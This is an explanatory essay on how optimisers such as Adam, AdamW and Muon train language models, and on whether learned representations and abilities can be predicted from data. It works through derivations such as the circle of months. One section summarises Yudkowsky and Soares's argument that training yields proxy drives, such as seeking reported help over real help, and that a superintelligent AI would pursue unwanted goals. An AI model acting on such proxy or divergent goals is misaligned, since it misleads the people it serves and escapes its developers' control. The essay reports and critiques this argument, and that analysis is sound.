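# Can we predict what a neural network will learn from its data and its optimiser?

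## How Adam and AdamW train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start at random values, and a program then changes them in small steps, many thousands of times, until the predictions fit a very large dataset.

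Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the optimiser, which is the rule for changing the weights. They do not specify what the network will be able to do after training, and how far anyone can predict this is still an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats what the theory studies as a coupled system of representation, training dynamics and statistical selection, not only as a class of functions.

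A representation is the pattern of activity inside the network by which it encodes an input. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a simple network in *The Rich and the Simple*. If its input is a point on a plane, given by two coordinates, each hidden unit between input and output multiplies the coordinates by its own two weights and adds the results. The unit's activity is that sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If one unit has weights (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), the point (3, 5) produces activities of 3 and 0, while the point (−2, 5) produces 0 and 2. The two activities show whether the point lies to the right or the left of centre, so "right or left" is a feature, a property of the input that the network encodes. The network does not encode height, because both units give the second coordinate a weight of zero. Which units a network of this kind ends up with depends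 partly on the optimiser. In a language model, the activity at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists rather than to a single unit.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of one quarter on the right token gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of the size of the training run, measured in parameters, data or computation.

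The gradient has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An entry of 10 means that raising the weight by 0.0001 would raise the loss by about 0.001. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so the program estimates it by averaging the gradients of the examples in a batch, a limited sample of the data. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size if the examples are independent.

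An update is one change to all the weights, computed from one batch. A single number, the seed, determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the seed, the data, the code and the computer's arithmetic stay the same, a second run repeats the first exactly. The outcome is then determined, but this alone doesn't let anyone predict it without doing the run.

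### Gradient descent and Adam

The oldest rule is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the gradient comes from a random batch:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Here t counts the updates, and wₜ₋₁ and wₜ are the values of one weight before and after update t. The gradient for that weight on the current batch is gₜ. The learning rate η is a small positive number the developer picks. The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards higher loss.

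Every weight has the same learning rate η, so the size of its step is proportional to its gradient. When gradients within one network differ by factors of thousands, a learning rate low enough for the weights with the largest gradients barely changes the others.

Adam deals with this by giving each weight a step size of its own. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, took the name from "adaptive moment estimation", the moments being the average of the gradient and the average of its square. They wanted to combine the strengths of two earlier methods, AdaGrad (2011), which suits gradients that are mostly zero, and RMSProp (2012), which suits problems that shift as training goes on. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages:

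mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Adam keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square. The constants β₁ (for m) and β₂ (for v) lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. Kingma and Ba recommended 0.9 and 0.999, which makes m roughly an average over the last ten updates and v over the last thousand.

Both averages start at zero, so at first they are much too small. After one update m is only a tenth of the gradient, and v only a thousandth of its square. Adam corrects this bias by dividing:

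m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

In these two lines βᵗ means β to the power t. It shrinks towards zero as training proceeds, so the correction gradually disappears. The update itself is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, by default 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero.

At the first update, with a learning rate of 0.001, one weight might have a gradient of 0.001 and another a gradient of 10.

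| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.001 | 10 |
| Step under gradient descent | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| m | 0.0001 | 1 |
| v | 0.000000001 | 0.1 |
| m̂ | 0.001 | 10 |
| √v̂ | 0.001 | 10 |
| Step under Adam | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |

Gradient descent moves the second weight ten thousand times as far as the first, while Adam moves both by the learning rate. This holds for any gradient much larger than ε because Adam's first step depends only on the gradient's sign, as Vasudeva and colleagues note. Without bias correction, the ratio of m to √v would be about 3.2 for both weights, and each would move more than three times as far.

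After that, the steps differ in size because the ratio depends on each weight's past gradients. A gradient that keeps the same sign and size keeps the ratio at 1 and the step equal to the learning rate. If the gradient flips between +10 and −10, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in m while √v̂ stays at 10, so the steps settle at about a twentieth of the learning rate. Kingma and Ba loosely call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio. Multiplying every gradient by a hundred would not change the steps, because the factor cancels in the ratio. The learning rate is therefore an approximate cap on how far a weight can move in one update. Under the default settings, though, a weight whose gradient first becomes nonzero late in training moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in that update.

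Adam and SGD give very different results on language models. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, tuned each optimiser separately and repeated the best settings with three seeds. It measured perplexity on text outside the training set, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20. Adam reached 21.86, while SGD reached only 53.62 even with a running average of the gradient.

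Scaling down overly large gradients narrowed that gap, bringing SGD to 37.76. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reached 23.23. So most of Adam's advantage at this size seems to come from evening out the step sizes across weights. Adam still had some further advantage, since it matched Signum's result with three quarters of the training budget.

### Weight decay and AdamW

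Developers usually also want to keep the weights from growing too large. Weight decay, an idea from the 1980s, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. With plain SGD, adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight w has the same effect. This penalty, known as L2 regularisation, adds λw to the gradient, and the coefficient λ sets its strength. Many software libraries also used L2 regularisation with Adam but called it weight decay.

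Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that an L2 penalty and weight decay are not the same for Adam. The penalty's gradient enters both running averages with the rest of the gradient, and Adam then divides it by √v̂, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than the others. If both weights in the worked example are 1 and λ is 0.1, the penalty raises their gradients from 0.001 and 10 to 0.101 and 10.1, but the first Adam step is still 0.001 for each, the same as without the penalty.

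AdamW, their remedy, keeps the decay outside the adaptive step:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ wₜ₋₁

The running averages now contain only gradients of the loss. For a weight of 1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the last term subtracts a further 0.0001, whatever the gradient is. Each of the two weights in the example goes from 1 to 0.9989.

The meaning of λ varies between papers. The formula above, with η multiplying the decay, is the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. Loshchilov and Hutter originally subtracted λw without multiplying it by the learning rate. Under their convention, a λ of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at every update, before any schedule scaled it down.

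In the paper's image recognition experiments, separating the decay from the adaptive step cut Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. It also made it possible to tune the learning rate and the decay more independently, which helps when each trial run takes a lot of compute.

### What large models use in 2026

Adam-style optimisers are still the most common choice for pretraining language models, according to Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA. For example, NVIDIA used AdamW to train *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model of about 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The learning rate rose to 0.00045, stayed there for most of the run and then fell to a hundredth of that. NVIDIA trained the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in the same way, but with a lower peak learning rate. A β₂ of 0.95 is usual for language models, though it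 is well below Kingma and Ba's 0.999. Orvieto and Gower cite evidence that the shorter memory helps to prevent sudden spikes in the loss.

The main alternative to Adam is Muon, which dates from 2024. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Adam treats each number separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Like Adam, Muon starts from a running average of the gradient, which is here a matrix M. Any matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the matrix along each of them. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but sets every strength to about 1, so that a few strong directions can't dominate the update. It does this by repeated matrix multiplication, without computing the factors themselves. Muon also needs less memory than Adam because it doesn't store a second running average.

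Muon has spread quickly among open models, whose developers publish their methods. The first very large model trained with it was *Kimi K2* (2025), which has one trillion parameters. Its developers used a variant called MuonClip to train it on 15.5 trillion tokens and saw no loss spikes. NVIDIA lists GLM-5 as another very large model trained with Muon. DeepSeek used Muon for most of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), citing faster convergence and better stability. Its later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a refinement that processes the parts of each attention layer separately, and notes that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also benefited from it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi says it is the first open model of that size. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training.

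AdamW still trains some parts of these models. In DeepSeek-V4, these are the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, and the weights that normalise activity between layers. In V4.1-Flash, AdamW trains only the normalisation weights, biases and scaling factors. DeepSeek also rescaled V4's Muon updates so that it could reuse the settings it had found for AdamW.

How much Muon improves on AdamW is less clear than Muon's popularity suggests. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a result that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models with several billion parameters. Wen et al. (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much smaller speed-up for Muon and its relatives, which shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, there would be little reason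 to use Muon on a trillion-parameter model. But Khona and colleagues still saw Muon beat AdamW in models of up to 72 billion parameters, notably with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse and Muon held up. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement.

Whether Muon or AdamW does better can depend on whether they are given equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared them on small models. Muon won every test in which both optimisers saw the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on language for a given training time, because Muon's own arithmetic took up more than half of the run. That overhead depends largely on scale and engineering. When NVIDIA ran Kimi K2 on 256 of its own processors, it measured only about 2% less useful computation per second with Muon than with AdamW.

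## The argument that abilities cannot be read off the data or the optimiser

AI developers often say that they grow their models rather than build them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits the comparison to his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Amodei likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that results is unpredictable and hard to explain. In Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard similarly compares a language model to a tomato plant that someone has watered and weeded without learning how it works.

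Behind the picture is an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers choose only the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the objective and the update rule.
2. The representations result from very many small updates, and nobody chooses any of these updates for its effect on the representations.
3. No known method short of training the network leads from the engineers' choices to the representations.
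4. The network's abilities depend on its representations.

Therefore, nobody can read the abilities off the engineers' choices.

### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the most alarming conclusion from this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose second chapter is titled *Grown, Not Crafted*. On the book's website, *Why does gradient descent matter?* distinguishes the code that engineers write from the AI itself. The code is readable, but it only adjusts the numbers that make up the AI, so an expert can know a lot about training and very little about what it has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant.

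Yudkowsky and Soares write that the optimiser finds its solution by "trial and error". Gradient descent is more directed than that, because it follows the gradient instead of guessing. But their point depends only on nobody having picked the solution.

They also extend the argument from abilities to drives. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they compare an AI to a squirrel, which hoards nuts by instinct rather than planning for winter, because the instinct evolved more easily than foresight. Gradient descent, they argue, likewise tends to produce whichever mechanism improves behaviour soonest. The training data may also fit two aims equally well, such as helping people and getting people to say they were helped. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something its makers never wanted. They can't say which drives will appear, but they are confident that these will be the wrong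 ones. That is a forecast based partly on the training procedure, so they can't also hold that nothing about the result is predictable.

Jack Clark (2025) argues more from experience in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, had spent a decade watching new capabilities appear as developers used more computation. He called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made", and too complex for anyone to have hoped to design. He thought people could neither fully explain nor predict particular behaviour, such as signs that a model registers what it is, but he was confident about the general trend. He said the scaling laws had "delivered on their promise", and noted that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars because they expected further gains.

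Amodei puts more weight on our ignorance of the mechanism, which he thinks may be temporary. In 2025 he said he would bet that within five to ten years researchers could examine a trained model and reliably diagnose most of its problems. Yudkowsky and Soares are far less hopeful, and guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the big problems require. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that developers still didn't know exactly how their models think. Even if this work fully succeeded, researchers would still have to train a network before they could tell what it had learned.

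### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 describes a real difference between neural networks and ordinary software. In Amodei's example, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that language models learn the fact that apples grow on trees without anyone programming it in.

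The word "only" needs some care, however, because developers make detailed choices with abilities in mind. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained with AdamW on 66.7% general web pages, 13.3% educational pages, 12% code and 8% science and mathematics. A developer who includes that much code presumably expects the model to be able to write code.

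Open-1B also illustrates the scale involved in premise 2. Each of the run's 80,957 updates could change all 1.61 billion parameters, for a total of up to about 130 trillion individual changes. No one could have checked how all of these affected the model's features.

Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a network encodes. Its *Intentional design* proposes working out what a given piece of data would teach a model by default, then intervening so that training produces something else. Goodfire notes that a crude intervention, such as removing the part of the gradient that corresponds to a concept, eventually fails if fitting the data requires that concept, because the network learns it in another form.

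In *do we understand how neural networks*, the blogger segyges puts premise 3 in everyday terms, saying there is no way to read the training code and work out what poem the network will write. The premise is about the methods people have now. A possible exception is training a smaller network, which is a method "short of training the network" and may reveal a lot about the larger one.

An experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares recount supports premise 4. Language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined the activity inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it answered this question. Some of the strongest activity was in parts of the network that usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses,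 the model answered correctly. The model's ability to compare two numbers therefore depended on how it represented them. The training text was known to be full of dates, but researchers connected them with this mistake only by looking inside the trained model.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The loss depends on the representations just as abilities do, and nobody can derive the representations in advance, yet the loss falls smoothly enough with scale for developers to extrapolate it. Within a single run it can be just as regular. For Open-1B, Gensyn fitted the formula

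L = 3.44 × T^(−0.050)

to the loss L on text outside the training set, where T is the number of training tokens so far, in billions. At the end of the run, with T = 400, the formula gives 2.55, and the measured loss was 2.58. Gensyn fitted the curve afterwards, so this was not a forecast. But it shows how simply one property of a network can behave when the network itself is very complicated. The pressure of a gas is similar. It depends on the motion of every molecule, and physicists calculate it without following any of them.

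The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that nobody can predict the abilities from the engineers' choices without knowing the representations in detail. Abilities might follow trends of their own, as the loss does, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Determined, but hard to predict

Calling the result of training unpredictable can mean three things: that the engineers' choices don't determine the result, that they do but no method could work it out faster than training the network, or that nobody has found such a method yet.

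Training gives the same result every time if the seed and the arithmetic are fixed. The arithmetic matters because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different processors group them differently. Many also generate different random numbers from the same seed. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used software library, warns that results may differ between kinds of processor even with identical seeds.

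Engineers can remove these differences. When training Open-1B, Gensyn fixed the order of every addition and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so anyone can now repeat any single update on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Repeating the whole run on one machine would be impractical, since it took 48 specialised processors almost 28 days, but many people can each check a few updates. The developers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a much larger model, also built deterministic training software, mainly to make faults easier to find, and report that it is only slightly slower.

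Gensyn could repeat Open-1B's training exactly but still ran into a problem it hadn't expected. To save computation, the model's main layers round their weights to a grid of 8-bit numbers, and Gensyn at first let training adjust the spacing of the grid. After about 2,000 updates, the gradient in the first part of the network grew to more than a thousand. The engineers changed one possible cause after another, including the order of the data and the learning rate, until they traced the fault to the grid. The gradients for its spacing were small but kept pointing the same way. AdamW turned them into full-sized steps, and the spacing drifted until it was too coarse for the weights. An engineer could have worked all this out beforehand from AdamW's formula and the design of the grid, but Gensyn discovered the problem by training.

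A much stronger version of the argument claims that no shortcut could exist. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) makes this claim precise. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and the conditions they act on, but only by simulation, applying the rules step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it.

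Training fits this scheme well. The optimiser's formula is the rule, the weights start in a known state, the batches arrive from outside, and an ability is a large-scale property of the result. Simulating the system means training the network. If an ability is weakly emergent, even a being with perfect knowledge and unlimited speed would have to run the training to predict it. Bedau means this as a fact about the system, not about human ignorance, but *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites a 2013 objection by Wilson that the idea only makes sense as a claim about what people know.

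Bedau concedes that there is usually no proof that a shortcut doesn't exist, so he relies on the fact that people have looked for one and not found it. Such evidence can be misleading. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes about n² steps, as it does with the method taught at school. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, heard the conjecture and found a faster method within a week.

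The most defensible claim about neural networks is that nobody today has a general shortcut for predicting what they will learn. Many particular predictions may still be possible. In the Game of Life, for example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle, a limit that Bedau derives from a theorem about computation. Yet it is easy to see from the rules that a two-by-two block of living cells never changes.

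### What "emergent" means

Writers on AI also use "emergent" in several senses, and the argument supports only some of them. In the widest sense, a property is emergent if it arises from simple parts without anyone designing it. CSET concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because people design only the network's simple structure and the training algorithm. It adds that such properties are hard, but not necessarily impossible, to predict from the parts. For example, the ability to write Spanish is emergent because nobody designs the mechanism, but it is easy to predict in a model trained on a lot of Spanish text.

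This sense owes much to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws can't necessarily reconstruct the world from them. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, about 30 years before they explained it. They lacked a theory at the right level, and once they found it, it helped Brian Josephson discover a further effect.

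Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make such a theory part of the definition of emergence. They say a system has emergent properties only if a new, simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water from quantities like pressure without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense makes prediction easier. They would call a language model emergent only if its good performance came with new, simplified representations inside the network.

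Since 2022, papers on language models have mostly used "emergent" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict them. In news coverage, the word often means little more than "surprising". CSET, for example, quotes a television report about AI systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". Surprise depends on what the observer already knew, so it isn't a property of the network.

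A snowflake is emergent in the widest sense, since nobody designs it, and Amodei lists snowflakes among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Some of its features are easier to predict than others. Its six-fold symmetry follows from the way water molecules lock together in ice. In the 1930s the physicist Ukichiro Nakaya grew snow crystals in a laboratory and found that temperature and humidity largely determine whether they become plates, needles or stars. Nobody can forecast the exact shape of the arms, which depends on the crystal's path through the cloud. A sudden change can still be easy to predict. Freezing is abrupt, but people have long known the temperature at which a pond will freeze.

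The product of 7,483 and 9,256 is fixed, and nobody would call it emergent just because most people don't know that it is 69,262,648 until they work it out. Some facts about it are easier to find. The last digit has to be 8, because 3 × 6 is 18, and rounding both numbers shows that the answer is about 70 million. Finding a digit in the middle requires most of the calculation.

A pocket calculator does the same sum with circuits that engineers designed for the purpose, so Krakauer and colleagues describe its functions as engineered, not emergent. Anyone who can read the circuit diagram can tell what the calculator will do before the factory makes it. Its abilities nevertheless appear all at once, because it may get every sum wrong until one vital connection is in place. So an ability can appear suddenly even when someone designed it and everyone expected it.

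### What might be predicted, and from what

As with the snowflake, the answer for a neural network may depend on the property being predicted. It may also depend on what information the forecaster has. A useful forecast comes before the training run and takes much less computation than the run itself. This excludes full simulation, which, as Bedau acknowledges, some philosophers refuse to call prediction.

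Each cell in the table describes what a forecaster would have to do to predict one of four targets from one of three sources of information, whether or not anyone has done it. "Coarse geometry" means the large-scale arrangement of the representations, or which inputs produce similar patterns of activity and which produce very different ones. The training procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and its settings. Smaller runs are networks trained in the same way with less compute.

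| Target | From the data | From the training procedure | From smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Estimate how predictable the text is for any model | Work out how fast the optimiser reduces the loss | Extrapolate a scaling law |
| Coarse geometry | Calculate it from statistics such as which words occur together | Work out which arrangements the optimiser favours among those that fit the data | Check whether networks of different sizes arrange the same inputs alike |
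| A particular feature | Show that encoding it helps to predict the next token | Show that the updates lead to it and not to an equally good alternative | See whether it appears in smaller networks, and with which seeds |
| An ability | Find examples of the task, or of the skills it combines | Work out when training will produce all the features the task needs | Extrapolate test scores, or a smoother measure of progress |

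Predicting one property of a network accurately doesn't guarantee that we can predict another. A forecaster with an accurate scaling law for the loss may still have no idea whether the model will be able to multiply. Some predictions about abilities are also harder than others. It is easier to predict that a model trained on code will write some working programs than to predict its score on a particular test or how large it must be to pass.

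It can also be possible to predict how often something will happen across many runs without being able to predict whether it will happen in a particular one. In the Game of Life, a glider is a group of five living cells that travels diagonally across the grid. For most random starting grids, the only way to tell whether a glider will soon appear is to run the grid. But Bedau points out that someone who runs enough random grids can estimate how often gliders appear in random grids in general. Similarly, if a researcher trained twenty small networks with different seeds and found a certain feature in fifteen of them, they could forecast that the next network of the same kind would have roughly a three in four chance of having it.

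## Representations that can be derived from the data

Contrary to premise 3, some representations can be derived from the engineers' choices without training the network. The months of the year are the clearest example. In many language models, the patterns of activity for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from the fact that, in English text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

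### Why the months form a circle

The proof is about word embedding models, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. It learns these lists only from co-occurrence, which is how often each pair of words appears within a few words of each other.

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The departure from chance is

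Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is 0 for a pair that meets as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 for a pair that meets twice as often.

Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that training word2vec comes close to solving a standard problem in linear algebra, finding the table of embeddings W that makes WWᵀ as close as possible to M. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue, gives each word's first coordinate. The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue gives the second coordinate in the same way, and so on. If the embeddings have enough coordinates, the arrangement of the months depends only on the 12-by-12 block of M for the months.

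Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval d between them, counted the short way round the year, and call it C(d). December and January are one month apart, and no two months are more than six apart. The row for January is then

C(0) C(1) C(2) C(3) C(4) C(5) C(6) C(5) C(4) C(3) C(2) C(1)

The row for February is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix is circulant if each row is the row above it shifted in this way.

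Now number the months from 0 to 11 and try a list whose entry for month j is cos(30°j), a wave that rises and falls once a year. Multiplying the matrix by this list means that, for each month i, we add up the wave's values at all twelve months, each weighted by C(d). Most months come in pairs, one d months after i and one d months before it, and their cosines combine:

cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°i)

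Every pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°i), so the total is λ cos(30°i), with

λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos 30° + 2C(2) cos 60° + 2C(3) cos 90° + 2C(4) cos 120° + 2C(5) cos 150° + C(6) cos 180°

Since λ is the same for every month, the wave is an eigenvector. The same steps work for sin(30°j), with the same λ. Month j therefore has the two coordinates

√(λ/6) cos(30°j) and √(λ/6) sin(30°j)

which put it on a circle, 30 degrees on from the month before.

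Faster waves, which go round two or more times a year, are eigenvectors too, and C determines which waves have the largest eigenvalues. If C(0) is 1 and C halves with each extra month, λ is 1.98 for the yearly wave, 0.98 for the twice-yearly wave and 0.61 for the wave that goes round three times. (A list of twelve equal numbers has a larger eigenvalue, but it moves all the months together and doesn't affect their arrangement.) So the yearly circle dominates, and the twice-yearly wave bends it into a saddle. In real text, co-occurrence does fall off roughly exponentially with the interval.

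The sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, so rotating the whole circle gives an equally good solution. The derivation therefore predicts the coarse geometry, meaning how the months lie relative to each other, but it can't predict which units or directions in the network will encode them.

### Testing the circle

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence figures for pairs of months depended on the interval between the months much as the derivation assumes, and the months' embeddings formed a circle. May was out of place because it is also a verb. The researchers calculated these embeddings from M instead of running word2vec, so this test supports the assumption about English more than the claim about training.

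Language models are a harder test of the theory because they learn from whole passages rather than a table of word pairs. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, the words "The month of the year is" followed by each month in turn. The activity at the last token again formed a circle. When the prompt was only the month's name, May stayed out of place through all the layers, but with the full sentence the distortion faded. The theory doesn't explain this effect of context, because it describes word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence.

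The approach also works for years and places, though less neatly. A timeline has two ends, so the theory predicts an open curve for historical years. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that how often two years co-occur around those periods no longer depends only on the interval between them. For 48 US states, a calculation from map distances broadly matched the main patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma. But the researchers had to leave out Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name took two tokens, as New York does.

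They also removed the evidence the derivation starts from. Their summary describes this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they set the entries of M for pairs of months to zero, as if those months occurred together only by chance. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the embeddings closely reproduced the erased co-occurrences.

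The information was still present in how often the months appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help. Because so many words follow the seasons, the yearly wave has a large eigenvalue, and changing 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries barely affects it. A forecaster who read only the sentences about months would therefore miss much of what produces the circle, and deleting those sentences would probably not remove it.

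### Other shapes

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the derivation to any symmetry that co-occurrence might have. They first repeated the calculation for the months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia, where the typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees.

They then studied the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. How often two chords occur close together stays nearly the same if both move up by the same interval, or if both are inverted so that rising intervals become falling ones. From this symmetry they predicted a circle of major chords interleaved with a circle of minor ones. The predicted positions matched embeddings calculated from the chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, but there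 they took the similarities between chords from the network's own activity rather than predicting them from the music.

Many concepts form a tree of categories, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words closer together on such a tree co-occur more often. They proved that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance on an idealised tree, then among the leading eigenvectors, those with larger eigenvalues separate larger branches. In their example, one eigenvector separates animals from plants, and others with smaller eigenvalues separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in word embeddings and in the output weights of a Gemma model with two billion parameters.

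### From word pairs to transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. One reason the statistics of word pairs shape them may be that transformers learn these simple statistics first. For simplified transformers, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) proves that the weights at first stay close to formulas built from statistics of the text, such as which token follows which and which tokens are interchangeable. The guarantee lasts for a number of updates inversely proportional to the learning rate, so it covers only early training.

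Experiments on real models support this. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much each kind of token attends to each other kind on average. They then replaced the attention in Pythia, a family of open language models, with these averages. Early in training, this left the loss on real text essentially unchanged in models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. So at that stage, the models' attention did nothing useful that depended on the particular passage. The losses of the original and modified models diverged around the time the original models began to continue patterns by copying from earlier in the same text, and the gap kept growing.

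Adler and colleagues also used their averages to predict how each token's typical representation changes from layer to layer, and these predictions were more accurate than those from co-occurrence alone. But the averages come from the trained network, so nobody could use them to predict its representations before training.

The circle of months doesn't depend on predicting the next token either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had already appeared formed an ordered circle of months.

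If researchers know the random process that generates an artificial dataset, they can go beyond word pairs and calculate everything that a context reveals about what comes next. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes the results as points whose arrangement depends on the process, and cites earlier work that found a similar arrangement in transformers' activity. Researchers can't do this for a real language model, because no one can write down the process that generates ordinary English.

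### What the circle does not reveal

We can correctly predict the shape of a representation and still not know how the network uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents the months on a circle but uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 to 8, the number of August, to get 14. The late layers then convert the sum back to the circle, where it corresponds to February. Someone who had correctly predicted the circle could easily have predicted that the model would find the answer by going half-way round it.

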